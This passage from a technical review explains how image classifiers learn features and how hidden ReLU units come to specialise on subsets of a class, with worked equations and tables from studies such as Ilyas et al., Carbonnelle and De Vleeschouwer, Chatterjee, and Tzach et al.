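Shape, texture and fingers are all visible to people, but a network can also learn from patterns that are not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

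$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after someone has made the most harmful small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Fur is probably a robust feature, because changing each pixel very slightly can't remove a dog's fur. A faint pattern spread over the whole image may be useful but not robust. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a feature adds them up with weights of 1 or −1, changing each number by 0.01 can shift the total by about 31, even though the image looks the same.

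To test whether such patterns are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful features:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a dog. To a person it still looks like a cat.
3. Label the changed image "dog" and add it to the new training set.
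4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

One version of the experiment used a random false class for each image, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the new label. The other used a fixed rule. If the rule labels every cat in the new set "dog", a network that learned from the visible cats would call real cats dogs.

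| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| random false classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| false classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the changed images must contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. The random version is less conclusive because the small changes may have added a little visible evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh, who found that this evidence could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The fixed rule is more convincing because a network that learned to rely on the visible content would consistently misclassify the test photographs.

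In the reverse experiment, they altered images to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial examples. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate and fairly resistant to small changes, which suggests that vulnerability to such changes comes partly from the features available in the data.

These experiments show that invisible patterns can support a good deal of accuracy, but they do not show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on them. They also did not examine single units. The results are still a reason for caution about a unit that matches dogs well, because its response could partly depend on a pattern that no human annotator would mark.

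### Competition between features that predict the label

When several features predict the label equally well, a network could learn all of them or only some. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with artificial images, in which they could control how well each feature predicts the label. Each image contained one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the shape, texture or colour from the activations in one of the network's upper layers. The more accurate this classifier is, the more decodable they consider the feature.

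Colour, shape and texture were all decodable well above chance even before training, with colour the easiest, then shape, then texture. Training a network to classify one feature usually made that feature more decodable and the irrelevant ones less so, but did not remove them entirely.

They then made two features predict the label perfectly. If every triangle is red and every other shape has its own colour, for example, a network can answer correctly from either shape or colour. The networks did not keep both equally:

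- **Colour and shape.** Colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet. Shape was much less so, and in some layers it was less decodable than before training.
- **Shape and texture.** Shape was considerably more decodable than texture.

ResNet-50 gave the same order. In both pairs, the feature that was easier to read from the untrained network won.

Shape was more decodable than texture in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the results of Geirhos and colleagues. But these experiments used simple artificial shapes and textures, while ImageNet contains photographs in which local patches are highly informative. They also measured what could be decoded from a network's hidden layers, whereas Geirhos and colleagues measured the network's answers. Hidden layers can contain information about shape that doesn't determine the answer, and Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier study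 that found shape more decodable than texture in the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen showed this in a small, fully connected network that received lists of ones and zeros instead of images. The harder feature, which no single weighted sum of the inputs could compute, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on an easy feature that agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Gradient descent can therefore trade some accuracy for ease of learning, although in convolutional networks this might happen at different levels of reliability.

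### Simple and complex features over the course of training

Competition explains why a network may neglect a feature it doesn't need. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed this explanation by training networks to output several features separately, so that every feature was necessary.

In their first experiment, a fully connected network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features:

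$$\text{easy} = A, \qquad \text{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of the other four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end of training its outputs for both were correct on all new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Suppose a layer has two units. The easy feature sets the first unit to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets the second to 1 or −1. If each value is equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variation and the hard one 10%, even though the next layer can recover both without error.

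The trained network had a similar imbalance. The easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one. Its share of the layer's final variation kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two directions in which the layer's activations varied most, the inputs formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature, so the plot gave little sign that the network also computed the hard one.

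The order of learning explains part of the difference. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The hard feature can also be built from its inputs in several ways, so some of its contribution may be spread over intermediate results. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them.

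Lampinen and colleagues found broadly similar biases in other settings, including ResNets and image tasks, but some combinations of network, training method and task weakened or even reversed them. The amount of activity that tracks a feature is therefore an unreliable measure of its importance to the network's answers. As a result, methods such as K-means and sparse autoencoders may find simple features more readily than complex ones that are equally important.

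## Observations of hidden units during training

Experiments with controlled images show which cues a network learns, but not how a particular unit comes to respond to one of them. To study this, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer recorded what happened at single units during training. These recordings led to the divide-and-conquer account. The networks were small and fully connected, so the units were neurons, not convolutional channels.

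### The sign of the training signal

Their network had two hidden layers of 512 units each and learned to classify the digits of MNIST. It trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, with dropout after each layer. At regular intervals, 2,350 times in all, they recorded two signals at randomly chosen units for 30,000 images:

- **The derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output, ∂L/∂a.** If it is negative for an image, a slightly higher output for that image would lower the loss.
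- **The unit's pre-activation.** This shows whether training actually moved the unit's response in the helpful direction.

For each pair of image and unit, the sign of the derivative was averaged over all the recordings. An average of −1 means a higher output would have helped every time, and an average of 1 means it would have hurt every time. If the derivative was negative in three quarters of the recordings and positive in the rest, the average is −0.5.

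They show the results for six units, one from each layer of three versions of the network, which used ReLU, a sigmoid function or no nonlinear function. In every case the average was 1 or −1 for most images. ISPGroup's *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training*, a short summary of the work, makes the slightly stronger claim that the sign is always constant.

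The images formed two groups of nearly equal size, one for which the unit's output should rise and one for which it should fall. The output of a binary classifier, which separates two categories, receives the same kind of signal, so Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer propose that each hidden unit learns as a binary classifier. In support of this, the recorded pre-activations for the two groups moved apart during training, although they still overlapped at the end.

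The constant signs are less surprising in the last hidden layer than they may seem. Suppose that a unit there has an outgoing weight v_c to the score for each class c. With the usual loss for classification,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_c p_c v_c - v_y$$

where p_c is the probability that the network currently gives to class c, and y is the correct class. The sum is an average of the outgoing weights. If the unit has a weight of 1 to the digits 0 to 4 and −1 to the digits 5 to 9, this average always lies between −1 and 1. For an image of a 3, the derivative is the average minus 1, which is never positive, whatever the network predicts. For an image of a 7 it is the average plus 1, which is never negative. The sign can vary only for classes whose weights lie between the extremes, or if the outgoing weights themselves change a great deal.

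The two groups in the last hidden layer therefore largely follow the labels. This helps explain why a unit becomes selective for certain classes, but not why it would respond to only some of the images in a class. Constant signs in the first hidden layer are more informative, because the signal reaches that layer through second-layer units that switch on and off as the weights change.

### Images that leave a unit at zero

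Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer observed that units could not separate their two groups completely, and suggested that each unit concentrates on a subset of the images. ReLU allows this because an image that leaves a unit at zero does not change the unit's incoming weights, even if the derivative ∂L/∂a indicates that a higher output would reduce the loss. In one ReLU unit they examined at the end of training, the images with positive pre-activations were much better separated into the two groups than the images with negative ones. A sigmoid unit whose pre-activations were all negative behaved similarly, because the sigmoid shrinks the training signal more as the pre-activation becomes more negative.

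In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) described ReLU and related functions as a form of local competition between units. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) reached a view close to divide and conquer by writing out the weight update for a ReLU network of any depth. In their equation, an image contributes to a weight's update only if it activates the units at both ends of that weight, and only along paths of active units from there to the output. Its contribution also depends on how far the network's output still is from the correct one. Each unit therefore adjusts to its own set of images, and an image that the layer as a whole already handles well has little further influence on any unit.

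They also measured how finely units divide the images of a class. For each layer, they recorded which units were on or off for every test image, then calculated how many different on/off lists the layer effectively used for a single class. This number could range from 1, if all the images of a class shared one list, to about 1,000, the number of test images in a class, if every image had its own. In networks with enough layers and units, trained on MNIST or on similar small pictures of clothing, it was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later ones, where a unit was on for nearly all the images of a class or for none.

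This supports the idea that units handle subsets, but only the earlier layers of these networks could divide a class by switching units on and off. In the later layers, every image of a class produces the same on/off list, so the list cannot distinguish two kinds of image within the class.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sign Code* that the on/off lists also contain most of what a network needs to classify an image. They kept only the sign of each unit's output and classified each image by finding the images with the most similar lists of signs. In several kinds of large image classifier, this was about as accurate as the full network. Which images activate a unit therefore seems to matter more than how strongly they activate it, at least when all the units are considered together.

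It is less clear how early the set of images that activates a unit becomes fixed. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) hypothesises, based on work with networks trained on ImageNet, that these sets largely stabilise during training. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports that, in a network of 16 hidden units that learned a two-class version of MNIST, units were still switching on and off for some images late in training. So a unit may specialise in a set of images that never becomes completely fixed.

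### Thirty patterns in two classes

Researchers can test whether units divide a single class only if they know what kinds of image the class contains, and nobody knows this exactly for photographs. *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) therefore uses artificial data. Carbonnelle's doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), describes the same experiment in more detail.

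Each sample is a list of 500 numbers. It starts as one of 30 patterns, each of which has the value 1 at five positions and 0 everywhere else. No two patterns have a 1 at the same position, and each class contains 15 patterns. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 then changes every number in the sample. The training data contain 500 samples of each pattern, labelled only with their class. The samples of one pattern therefore form an intraclass cluster, which is a group of similar samples within a class that has no label of its own. Among photographs, the nearest equivalent might be the images of cars that show a wheel from the side.

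The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units without biases, and a single output giving the probability of one of the two classes. It classified 96.1% of new samples correctly. Carbonnelle monitored 50 hidden units during training and displayed the ten with the largest outgoing weights, which have the most influence on the output. The results therefore do not show how common their behaviour is among less influential units.

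In each of the ten units, the patterns of one class spread apart during training. The average pre-activation rose for patterns where it was already high and fell for patterns where it was low. Peiffer and colleagues call this the winner-take-most effect. By the end of training, the distribution of the unit's pre-activations for that class had two separate humps. Some units separated patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes, although the labels reward only separation between classes.

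The training signal seems to forbid this. In a network with one output,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = v\,(p - y)$$

where v is the unit's outgoing weight, p is the predicted probability and y is 1 or 0 depending on the class. The sign is the same for all samples of a class as long as v does not change sign. (*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that it will not, under the strong assumption that samples of different classes activate different units from the start.) For a unit with a positive v, every sample of class 1 calls for a higher output. The winner-take-most effect occurred in the class whose samples all called for a higher output, and yet the unit's response to some of its patterns fell.

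### How some patterns come to excite a unit less

Peiffer and colleagues explain this through a sequence of steps:

1. The starting weights are random, so each unit begins with a different ranking of the patterns.
2. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a sum over the samples that activate it. A pattern with a high average pre-activation has more active samples than one with a low average, so it contributes more to the sum.
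3. The network soon classifies most samples correctly, and their contributions shrink. The remaining loss comes increasingly from difficult samples, in which the noise happens to resemble the other class.
4. Difficult samples push the weights against the class they resemble. Patterns with many active samples can offset this, while patterns with few cannot. As the unit's response to a weaker pattern falls, still fewer of its samples activate the unit.
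5. Other units started with a different ranking, so they come to respond to the patterns that this unit has lost.

The third step relies on a definition of difficulty. For a sample x,

$$d(x) = \Big\langle x,\ \sum_{\text{other class}} c_k \Big\rangle - \Big\langle x,\ \sum_{\text{own class}} c_k \Big\rangle$$

where c_k is pattern k without noise. This adds up the sample's values at the 75 positions used by the other class and subtracts those at the 75 positions used by its own. Without noise the result is −5. Noise at 150 positions adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150, or about 4.9, so d(x) is positive for roughly 15% of samples. These are the difficult ones.

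During the first few steps of training, the loss on the difficult samples rose while the loss on the others fell. Around the sixth step, the two groups contributed equally to the total loss, and the patterns began to spread apart at about the same time. This timing supports the explanation, but a third change in the network could also have caused both.

#### A unit with two patterns

In a constructed example, a ReLU unit has two inputs and an outgoing weight of 1. Pattern P is the input (1, 0) and pattern Q is (0, 1), and both belong to class 1. The unit's incoming weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.1, so it happens to respond more strongly to P. There are two noisy samples of each pattern and one difficult sample, D, from class 0. D's own pattern lies on other inputs, which have zero weight in this unit, but noise has given D a value of 0.5 on both of the first two inputs.

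The table shows the network after it has learned to classify P and Q fairly well, when their derivatives are only −0.1. The network still gives D a 0.4 probability of belonging to class 1, so D's derivative is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, each active sample changes the weights by −∂L/∂a times its input.

| Sample | Input | Pre-activation | ∂L/∂a | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
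| P, first | (1, 0.4) | 0.54 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P, second | (1, −0.4) | 0.46 | −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Q, first | (0.4, 1) | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Q, second | (−0.4, 1) | −0.10 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | | 0.04 | −0.10 |

Both samples of P activate the unit, so they raise w₁ by 0.20. Only one sample of Q activates it, so Q raises w₂ by 0.10. P therefore accounts for two thirds of the combined increase. D lowers both weights by 0.20. After the step, w₁ is 0.54 and w₂ is 0. The unit's average response to P has risen and its average pre-activation for Q has fallen, even though the desired change for every sample of Q was an increase.

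This would not have happened earlier in training. If the network gave every sample a probability of 0.5, all the derivatives would have a size of 0.5, and the same sums would give increases of 0.95 for P's weight and 0.25 for the other.

In this example, the unit's preference for P grows because of ReLU. Without ReLU, the second sample of Q would add −0.04 to w₁ and 0.10 to w₂. The total change in each weight would then be zero, and the unit would keep only its initial slight preference for P. A second ReLU unit that started with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 would change in the opposite way and end up favouring Q.

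#### Why only one class divides

The effect appears only in the class whose samples push the output up. Peiffer and colleagues suggest that this is because a fall in the unit's response to a pattern of this class reinforces itself. Some of the pattern's samples stop activating the unit and so no longer counteract the fall. In the other class, a mistaken change raises the unit's response to a pattern. More of that pattern's samples then activate the unit, and because they all push the output down, they reverse the change.

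### Three changes that prevent the effect

In separate experiments, Peiffer and colleagues removed ReLU, reduced the hidden layer to a single unit, and lowered the standard deviation of the noise in the training samples from 0.4 to 0.1. In each case, the patterns of a class no longer spread apart, and the hidden units separated only the two classes. Accuracy fell to about 80%, or between 80% and 84% in Carbonnelle's account.

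For the first two changes, the drop is weak evidence that dividing the classes improves accuracy, because it has a simpler explanation. Without ReLU, the whole network computes one weighted sum of its inputs, and with a single hidden unit, its answer depends on just one. The best such sum adds the 75 positions of one class and subtracts the 75 positions of the other, and the noise makes it wrong for about 15% of samples, as calculated above. So neither kind of network can do much better than 85%, however it learns.

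The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much a division of labour helps. A network could have one ReLU unit for each pattern, which adds up the pattern's five positions, and an output that adds the units for one class and subtracts those for the other. ReLU would remove the negative half of the noise from the 29 units whose patterns are absent. The total noise would fall from 4.9 to about 3.0, while the average signal would fall only from 5 to 4.6, raising accuracy to about 94%. The trained network, with 1,000 units, was slightly more accurate, at 96.1%.

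Training with less noise is the most informative of the three changes, because this network had ReLU and 1,000 units and could have divided the patterns. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that a sample is difficult is about 1 in 50,000, so the 15,000 training samples probably included none. A single weighted sum classified all of them, and the units did not specialise any further. The low accuracy must come from tests on noisier samples, since this sum would almost never fail at the lower noise level. The result supports the claim that difficult samples cause units to specialise, and it shows that ReLU and a wide layer do not make them specialise if the task does not require it.

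Too much noise was also harmful. When Peiffer and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the training noise to 1.2, the network memorised its training samples and handled the patterns in a visibly different way. The network trained with a standard deviation of 0.4 did better across a wide range of test noise levels than those trained with much more or much less noise.

Carbonnelle's thesis contains four more comparisons, in which the patterns of a class spread apart more in the networks with higher accuracy:

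| Network and training | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,500 training samples | random half of the inputs set to zero at each step | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| One hidden layer, 1,500 training samples | earlier training on the same 30 patterns, assigned to the classes at random | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| One hidden layer, 15,000 training samples | only 1,500 training samples | 96.1% | 81.0% |
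| Five hidden layers, 15,000 training samples | learning rate 27 times lower | 97.7% | 84.1% |

In the second row, the earlier training gave the network the wrong grouping of patterns, so it could not have helped by teaching the classes. It could have helped by leaving units that already distinguished the patterns, and the recordings show that the patterns of a class were far apart when the second round of training began. The other changes affect training in many ways, so they show that the effect and accuracy are correlated in this set-up, but not that one causes the other.

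### Coherent gradients

The second step of the explanation, in which samples that share a pattern reinforce one another, comes from the coherent-gradients hypothesis. Chatterjee (2020) proposed it in *Coherent Gradients* to explain more broadly why networks that can memorise random labels still learn patterns that hold for new images.

The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its samples. Write g for the sum and g_e for the gradient of sample e. Then

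$$\lVert g \rVert^2 = \sum_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{e \neq e'} \langle g_e, g_{e'} \rangle$$

Suppose 100 samples each have a gradient of length 1. If all the gradients point in the same direction, their sum has length 100, but if they are all at right angles to each other, it has length only 10. Gradient descent therefore changes the network fastest in directions that help many samples at once, and similar samples tend to share such directions.

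Chatterjee's later paper with Piotr Zielinski, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), illustrates this with samples whose gradients each have one component of their own and one in common. With three samples, the gradients might be (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 3), so the shared component is three times as large as each of the others. Taking the median of each component gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which removes everything that helps only one sample. In their example, training with the median eliminated the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

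Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST with a fully connected network of 2,048 hidden ReLU units. He shuffled the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images, which makes images with the same label less alike. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly but took longer when more labels were shuffled. Within each mixed set, it learned the images with unaltered labels faster than those with shuffled ones.

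He then estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss at every step. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the images with unaltered labels contributed more at first. After a few steps the network had learned most of them, and the images with shuffled labels then contributed more. This change did not occur when he assigned the images to the two groups at random as a control. It did not occur with 75% of the labels shuffled either, probably because the shuffled images were so numerous.

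This crossover resembles the point at which difficult samples come to dominate the loss in the experiment with 30 patterns. In Chatterjee's experiment, however, the late gradients come from wrong labels, and the network can reduce the loss on those images only by memorising them. The difficult samples of Peiffer and colleagues have correct labels and contain one of the patterns, so the network can fit them by detecting patterns more precisely. A late shift towards difficult samples can lead to specialised units or to memorisation, depending on whether those samples have anything in common.

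The hypothesis is also about the network's weights as a whole. It explains why samples with a shared pattern change the network together, but it does not predict that different units will learn different patterns. The account needs ReLU and the random differences between units to explain that. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (2026) uses theorems to analyse how individual ReLU units align and compete under gradient descent in networks with one hidden layer, whereas the account has no theorem-based argument of this kind.

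### From artificial patterns to wheels and heads

Carbonnelle looked for the winner-take-most effect in two less artificial settings. In the first, a network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, so each class contained five digits that the labels did not distinguish. The network reached 98% accuracy, and its most influential units separated digits within a class in the same way as they had separated patterns. This is the best direct evidence that the effect can produce something like a concept-like feature, because the clusters here are shapes that people draw and name.

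The second network had five hidden layers and was trained on the 30 patterns. The effect appeared in the first three hidden layers and in some units of the fourth, which agrees with Davel and colleagues' finding that late layers treat all images of a class alike. Several units separated a single pattern from all the others, including those of its own class, whereas units in the network with one hidden layer had favoured a group of patterns. A unit that singles out one pattern is much closer to a wheel detector. Carbonnelle suggests that such units form because the sign of the training signal depends less on the class in layers further from the output.

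Both experiments differ greatly from training a convolutional network on photographs. Each of the 30 patterns has fixed positions that no other pattern uses, whereas wheels can appear anywhere in a photograph and have curves in common with plates and clocks. A convolutional unit also uses the same weights at every position, so it can be active in one part of a photograph and zero in another. If the account holds for such a unit, the subset it handles must consist of image patches, and a single photograph could supply patches to many units. The experiments with 30 patterns also used full batches and Layca, a variant of gradient descent that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer designed to control how far each layer's weights rotate during training. Ordinary training uses small batches and has no such control.

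The account's explanation of wheel and head units is therefore an inference. It depends on the assumptions that photographs with the same label fall into groups, that these groups excite units differently from the start, and that enough photographs are too difficult to classify by treating the whole class alike. Under these assumptions, some units would come to respond to cars seen from the side and others to cars seen from the front, and a person might describe the first kind as wheel detectors. The first assumption is plausible for ImageNet, where one class can include close-ups, whole objects and several varieties of the same thing. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured intraclass clusters to investigate whether units in image networks do separate such groups.

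## Measurements of how trained networks divide classes among units

If the divide-and-conquer account holds for image networks, their units should separate images that carry the same label, such as images of roses and tulips in a class called "flowers". Researchers have looked for this in convolutional networks trained on photographs, but they use "divide" in several senses, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A network could divide the images of one class among its units, divide the labels so that each unit supports only a few of them, or split a whole task into subproblems.

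### The natural clustering prior

A prior is an assumption about the data that favours some solutions over others that fit the training images equally well. Carbonnelle proposes in his thesis that deep networks benefit from a "natural clustering prior", which has three parts:

- Natural images fall into clusters of similar images.
- A labelled class usually contains several clusters.
- Each cluster contains images from only one class.

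Suppose that a class contains red roses and yellow sunflowers. A classifier that treats them as one cluster will also assign most images that lie between them to the class, while one that treats them as two clusters can assign those images to other classes. Both classifiers can fit the training images perfectly and still classify new images differently.

Label hierarchies support the second part of the prior. CIFAR-100, for example, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, one of which contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The third part is less certain, because images that look alike can belong to different classes. *Learning Multiple Categories on Deep Convolution Networks* (Hajaj and Gillies, 2018) reports that ImageNet labels some convertibles as sports cars and some sports cars as convertibles, so similar open-topped sports cars are split between two classes.

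### Four measures of clustering within a class

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained networks on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and checked whether they separated the subclasses anyway. They designed four measures, two of which need subclass labels:

| Measure | Applied to | What it compares | Needs subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass selectivity | units | responses to one subclass and to the rest of its superclass | yes |
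| Silhouette score | layers | distances within a subclass and to other subclasses | yes |
| Spread of responses | units | variation within a class and over all images | no |
| Spread of distances | layers | variation in the distances between images, within a class and over all images | no |

For each image, they took the highest pre-activation in a unit's map. If μ is the average of these values and σ their standard deviation, the subclass selectivity of a unit is

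$$\frac{\mu_{\text{subclass}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma_{\text{subclass}} + \sigma_{\text{rest}}}$$

For example, a unit might average 3 for roses and −1 for the other flowers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Its selectivity for roses is then (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.

For the silhouette score, each image is a point whose coordinates are its activations across a whole layer. An image's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other images in its subclass and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other subclass. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6.

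The spread of responses is simply

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{class}}}{\sigma_{\text{all images}}}$$

For example, with ten classes of equal size, a unit might output 4 for half the images of one class and 0 for all other images. Its standard deviation is then 2 within that class and about 0.87 over all images, so the ratio is 2.3. If the unit output 4 for every image of the class, the ratio would be 0. The measure is therefore higher for units that divide a class than for units that detect all of it. The spread of distances is the same ratio, calculated from the distances between pairs of images in a layer.

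A large spread in a unit's responses does not necessarily mean that they form clusters, because a unit that responds more strongly to larger flowers would also have a large spread. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest that it might be better to measure whether a unit's responses to a class form two separate humps.

### How closely the measures follow accuracy

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer applied the measures to 528 networks. They varied the learning rate, batch size, optimiser (the version of gradient descent), weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, data augmentation, width and depth. Most of the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so they differed mainly in how well they generalised to new images.

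They compared the networks using Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of networks counts as 1 if the one with more clustering is also more accurate on new images, and as −1 if it is less accurate. The coefficient is the average over pairs, so 0.7 means that 85% of pairs agree. They calculated it separately for changes in each setting and averaged the eight results:

| Networks | Number | Subclass selectivity | Silhouette score | Spread of responses | Spread of distances | Sharpness |
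|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNets, CIFAR-100 superclasses | 192 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Wide ResNets, all CIFAR-100 classes | 192 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.33–0.48 |
| VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 144 | – | – | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.68 |

Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. It had been the most promising predictor of generalisation in an earlier large comparison, but the clustering measures predicted it better overall in all three sets of networks.

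The two unit measures used the 30 units with the highest values for each subclass or class, but the results hardly depended on this number. The correlation for subclass selectivity was still 0.69 with only the most selective unit for each subclass, out of roughly 2,000 to 3,000 units in the network. This fits the idea that a few units specialise in each subclass, although the most selective unit's value might also reflect the selectivity of many other units.

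In one accurate network, the responses of the unit most selective for rockets gradually separated during training from its responses to the rest of the superclass, as if it had been trained to find rockets. The unit for rays, the subclass with the median selectivity, did the same to a lesser extent. The rocket unit is atypical, since very few subclasses had a unit as selective. It might also respond to the sky behind the rockets instead of the rockets.

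All four measures tended to rise with depth, although both measures of spread dropped sharply in the last hidden layer. Image networks therefore seem to keep the differences within a class to a greater depth than the small networks of Davel and colleagues, whose later layers responded alike to nearly all images of a class.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Changing one setting at a time guards against a measure that only works for, say, learning rates. But a setting could still affect clustering and accuracy separately. Data augmentation, which in these experiments shifted and flipped the training images, makes individual images harder to memorise. This could both improve accuracy on new images and lead units to respond to petals or leaves, without the second effect causing the first. The clustering measures all had a correlation of 1.0 for this setting, which we could expect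 whether or not clustering improves accuracy.

The way the measures were chosen also weakens the evidence a little. Carbonnelle's thesis lists correlation with generalisation among the principles for designing them, and some details, such as using the median over subclasses, gave slightly better results than the alternatives. The correlations are too strong and consistent for these choices to account for them fully, but they are not an independent test.

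The thesis adds a fifth measure that uses only the network's answers. It blends two training images of the same superclass in varying proportions and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops. If the network treats roses and tulips as separate clusters, the drop should be larger between a rose and a tulip than between two roses. This measure had a correlation of only 0.48, so the evidence that networks separate subclasses internally is stronger than the evidence that this separation affects their answers.

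Carbonnelle acknowledges that the case for a causal link rests on correlations and informal arguments. The winner-take-most effect in small networks is a possible mechanism. A more direct test would change the amount of clustering during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did for class selectivity, and then measure accuracy.

### The labels that one unit supports

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, studied how a network divides its labels. They describe their method as a measurement of single filters, each of which corresponds to one unit. Their main example is a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10:

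1. Train the whole network, then choose a layer and freeze all the weights up to it.
2. Connect the outputs of that layer directly to ten new label scores, and train only these connections.
3. Set all the new weights to zero except those that come from one unit.
4. Run the 10,000 test images through the network. For each true label, add up the score that the unit gives to each of the ten labels. This makes a 10 by 10 table.
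5. Divide the table by its largest entry and mark every entry above 0.3.
6. Find groups of labels whose entries with themselves and with one another are all marked. These are the unit's clusters. Any other marked entry counts as noise.

These "clusters" are sets of labels, unlike the clusters of similar images in the previous measurements.

In layer 13, the last convolutional layer, each unit passes on a single number after pooling. Its contribution to a label's score is this number times one weight. Here is part of the table for an imaginary unit, with averages instead of sums:

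| True label | Average activation | Cat score (weight 1.0) | Dog score (weight 0.9) | Horse score (weight 0.8) | Truck score (weight −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| dog | 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| horse | 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The largest entry is 4, so the method marks every entry above 1.2. The marked entries form a block of cat, dog and horse, which is the unit's cluster.

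This arithmetic also explains why a unit in layer 13 always outputs the same label when it classifies images alone, a result that Tzach and colleagues call counterintuitive. In the example, cat has the largest weight, so the output is cat whenever the unit is active, even for a truck. The unit is useful because its activation differs between labels, but the network needs other units to distinguish the three.

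The clusters became cleaner in later layers:

| Layer | Accuracy of the new label scores | Clusters per unit | Labels per cluster | Noise entries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 85.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 94% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 94% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Tzach and colleagues suggest that training finds it hard to form several clusters in one unit while keeping the noise low. For layer 13, part of the explanation is simpler. A unit with only one output number cannot have two separate clusters without noise. If aᵢ is its average activation for label i and vᵢ its weight to that label, then

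$$(a_i v_j)(a_j v_i) = (a_i v_i)(a_j v_j)$$

If both factors on the right are above the threshold, at least one entry on the left must be too, and that entry links the two clusters. A unit in layer 10 passes on four numbers, one for each remaining position, so this limit does not apply to it.

### How weak votes add up

Tzach and colleagues explain the network's accuracy by adding up the units' contributions. Layer 13 has 512 units. If each unit supports three of the ten labels, and all labels are equally common, each label appears in about 150 clusters (512 × 3/10).

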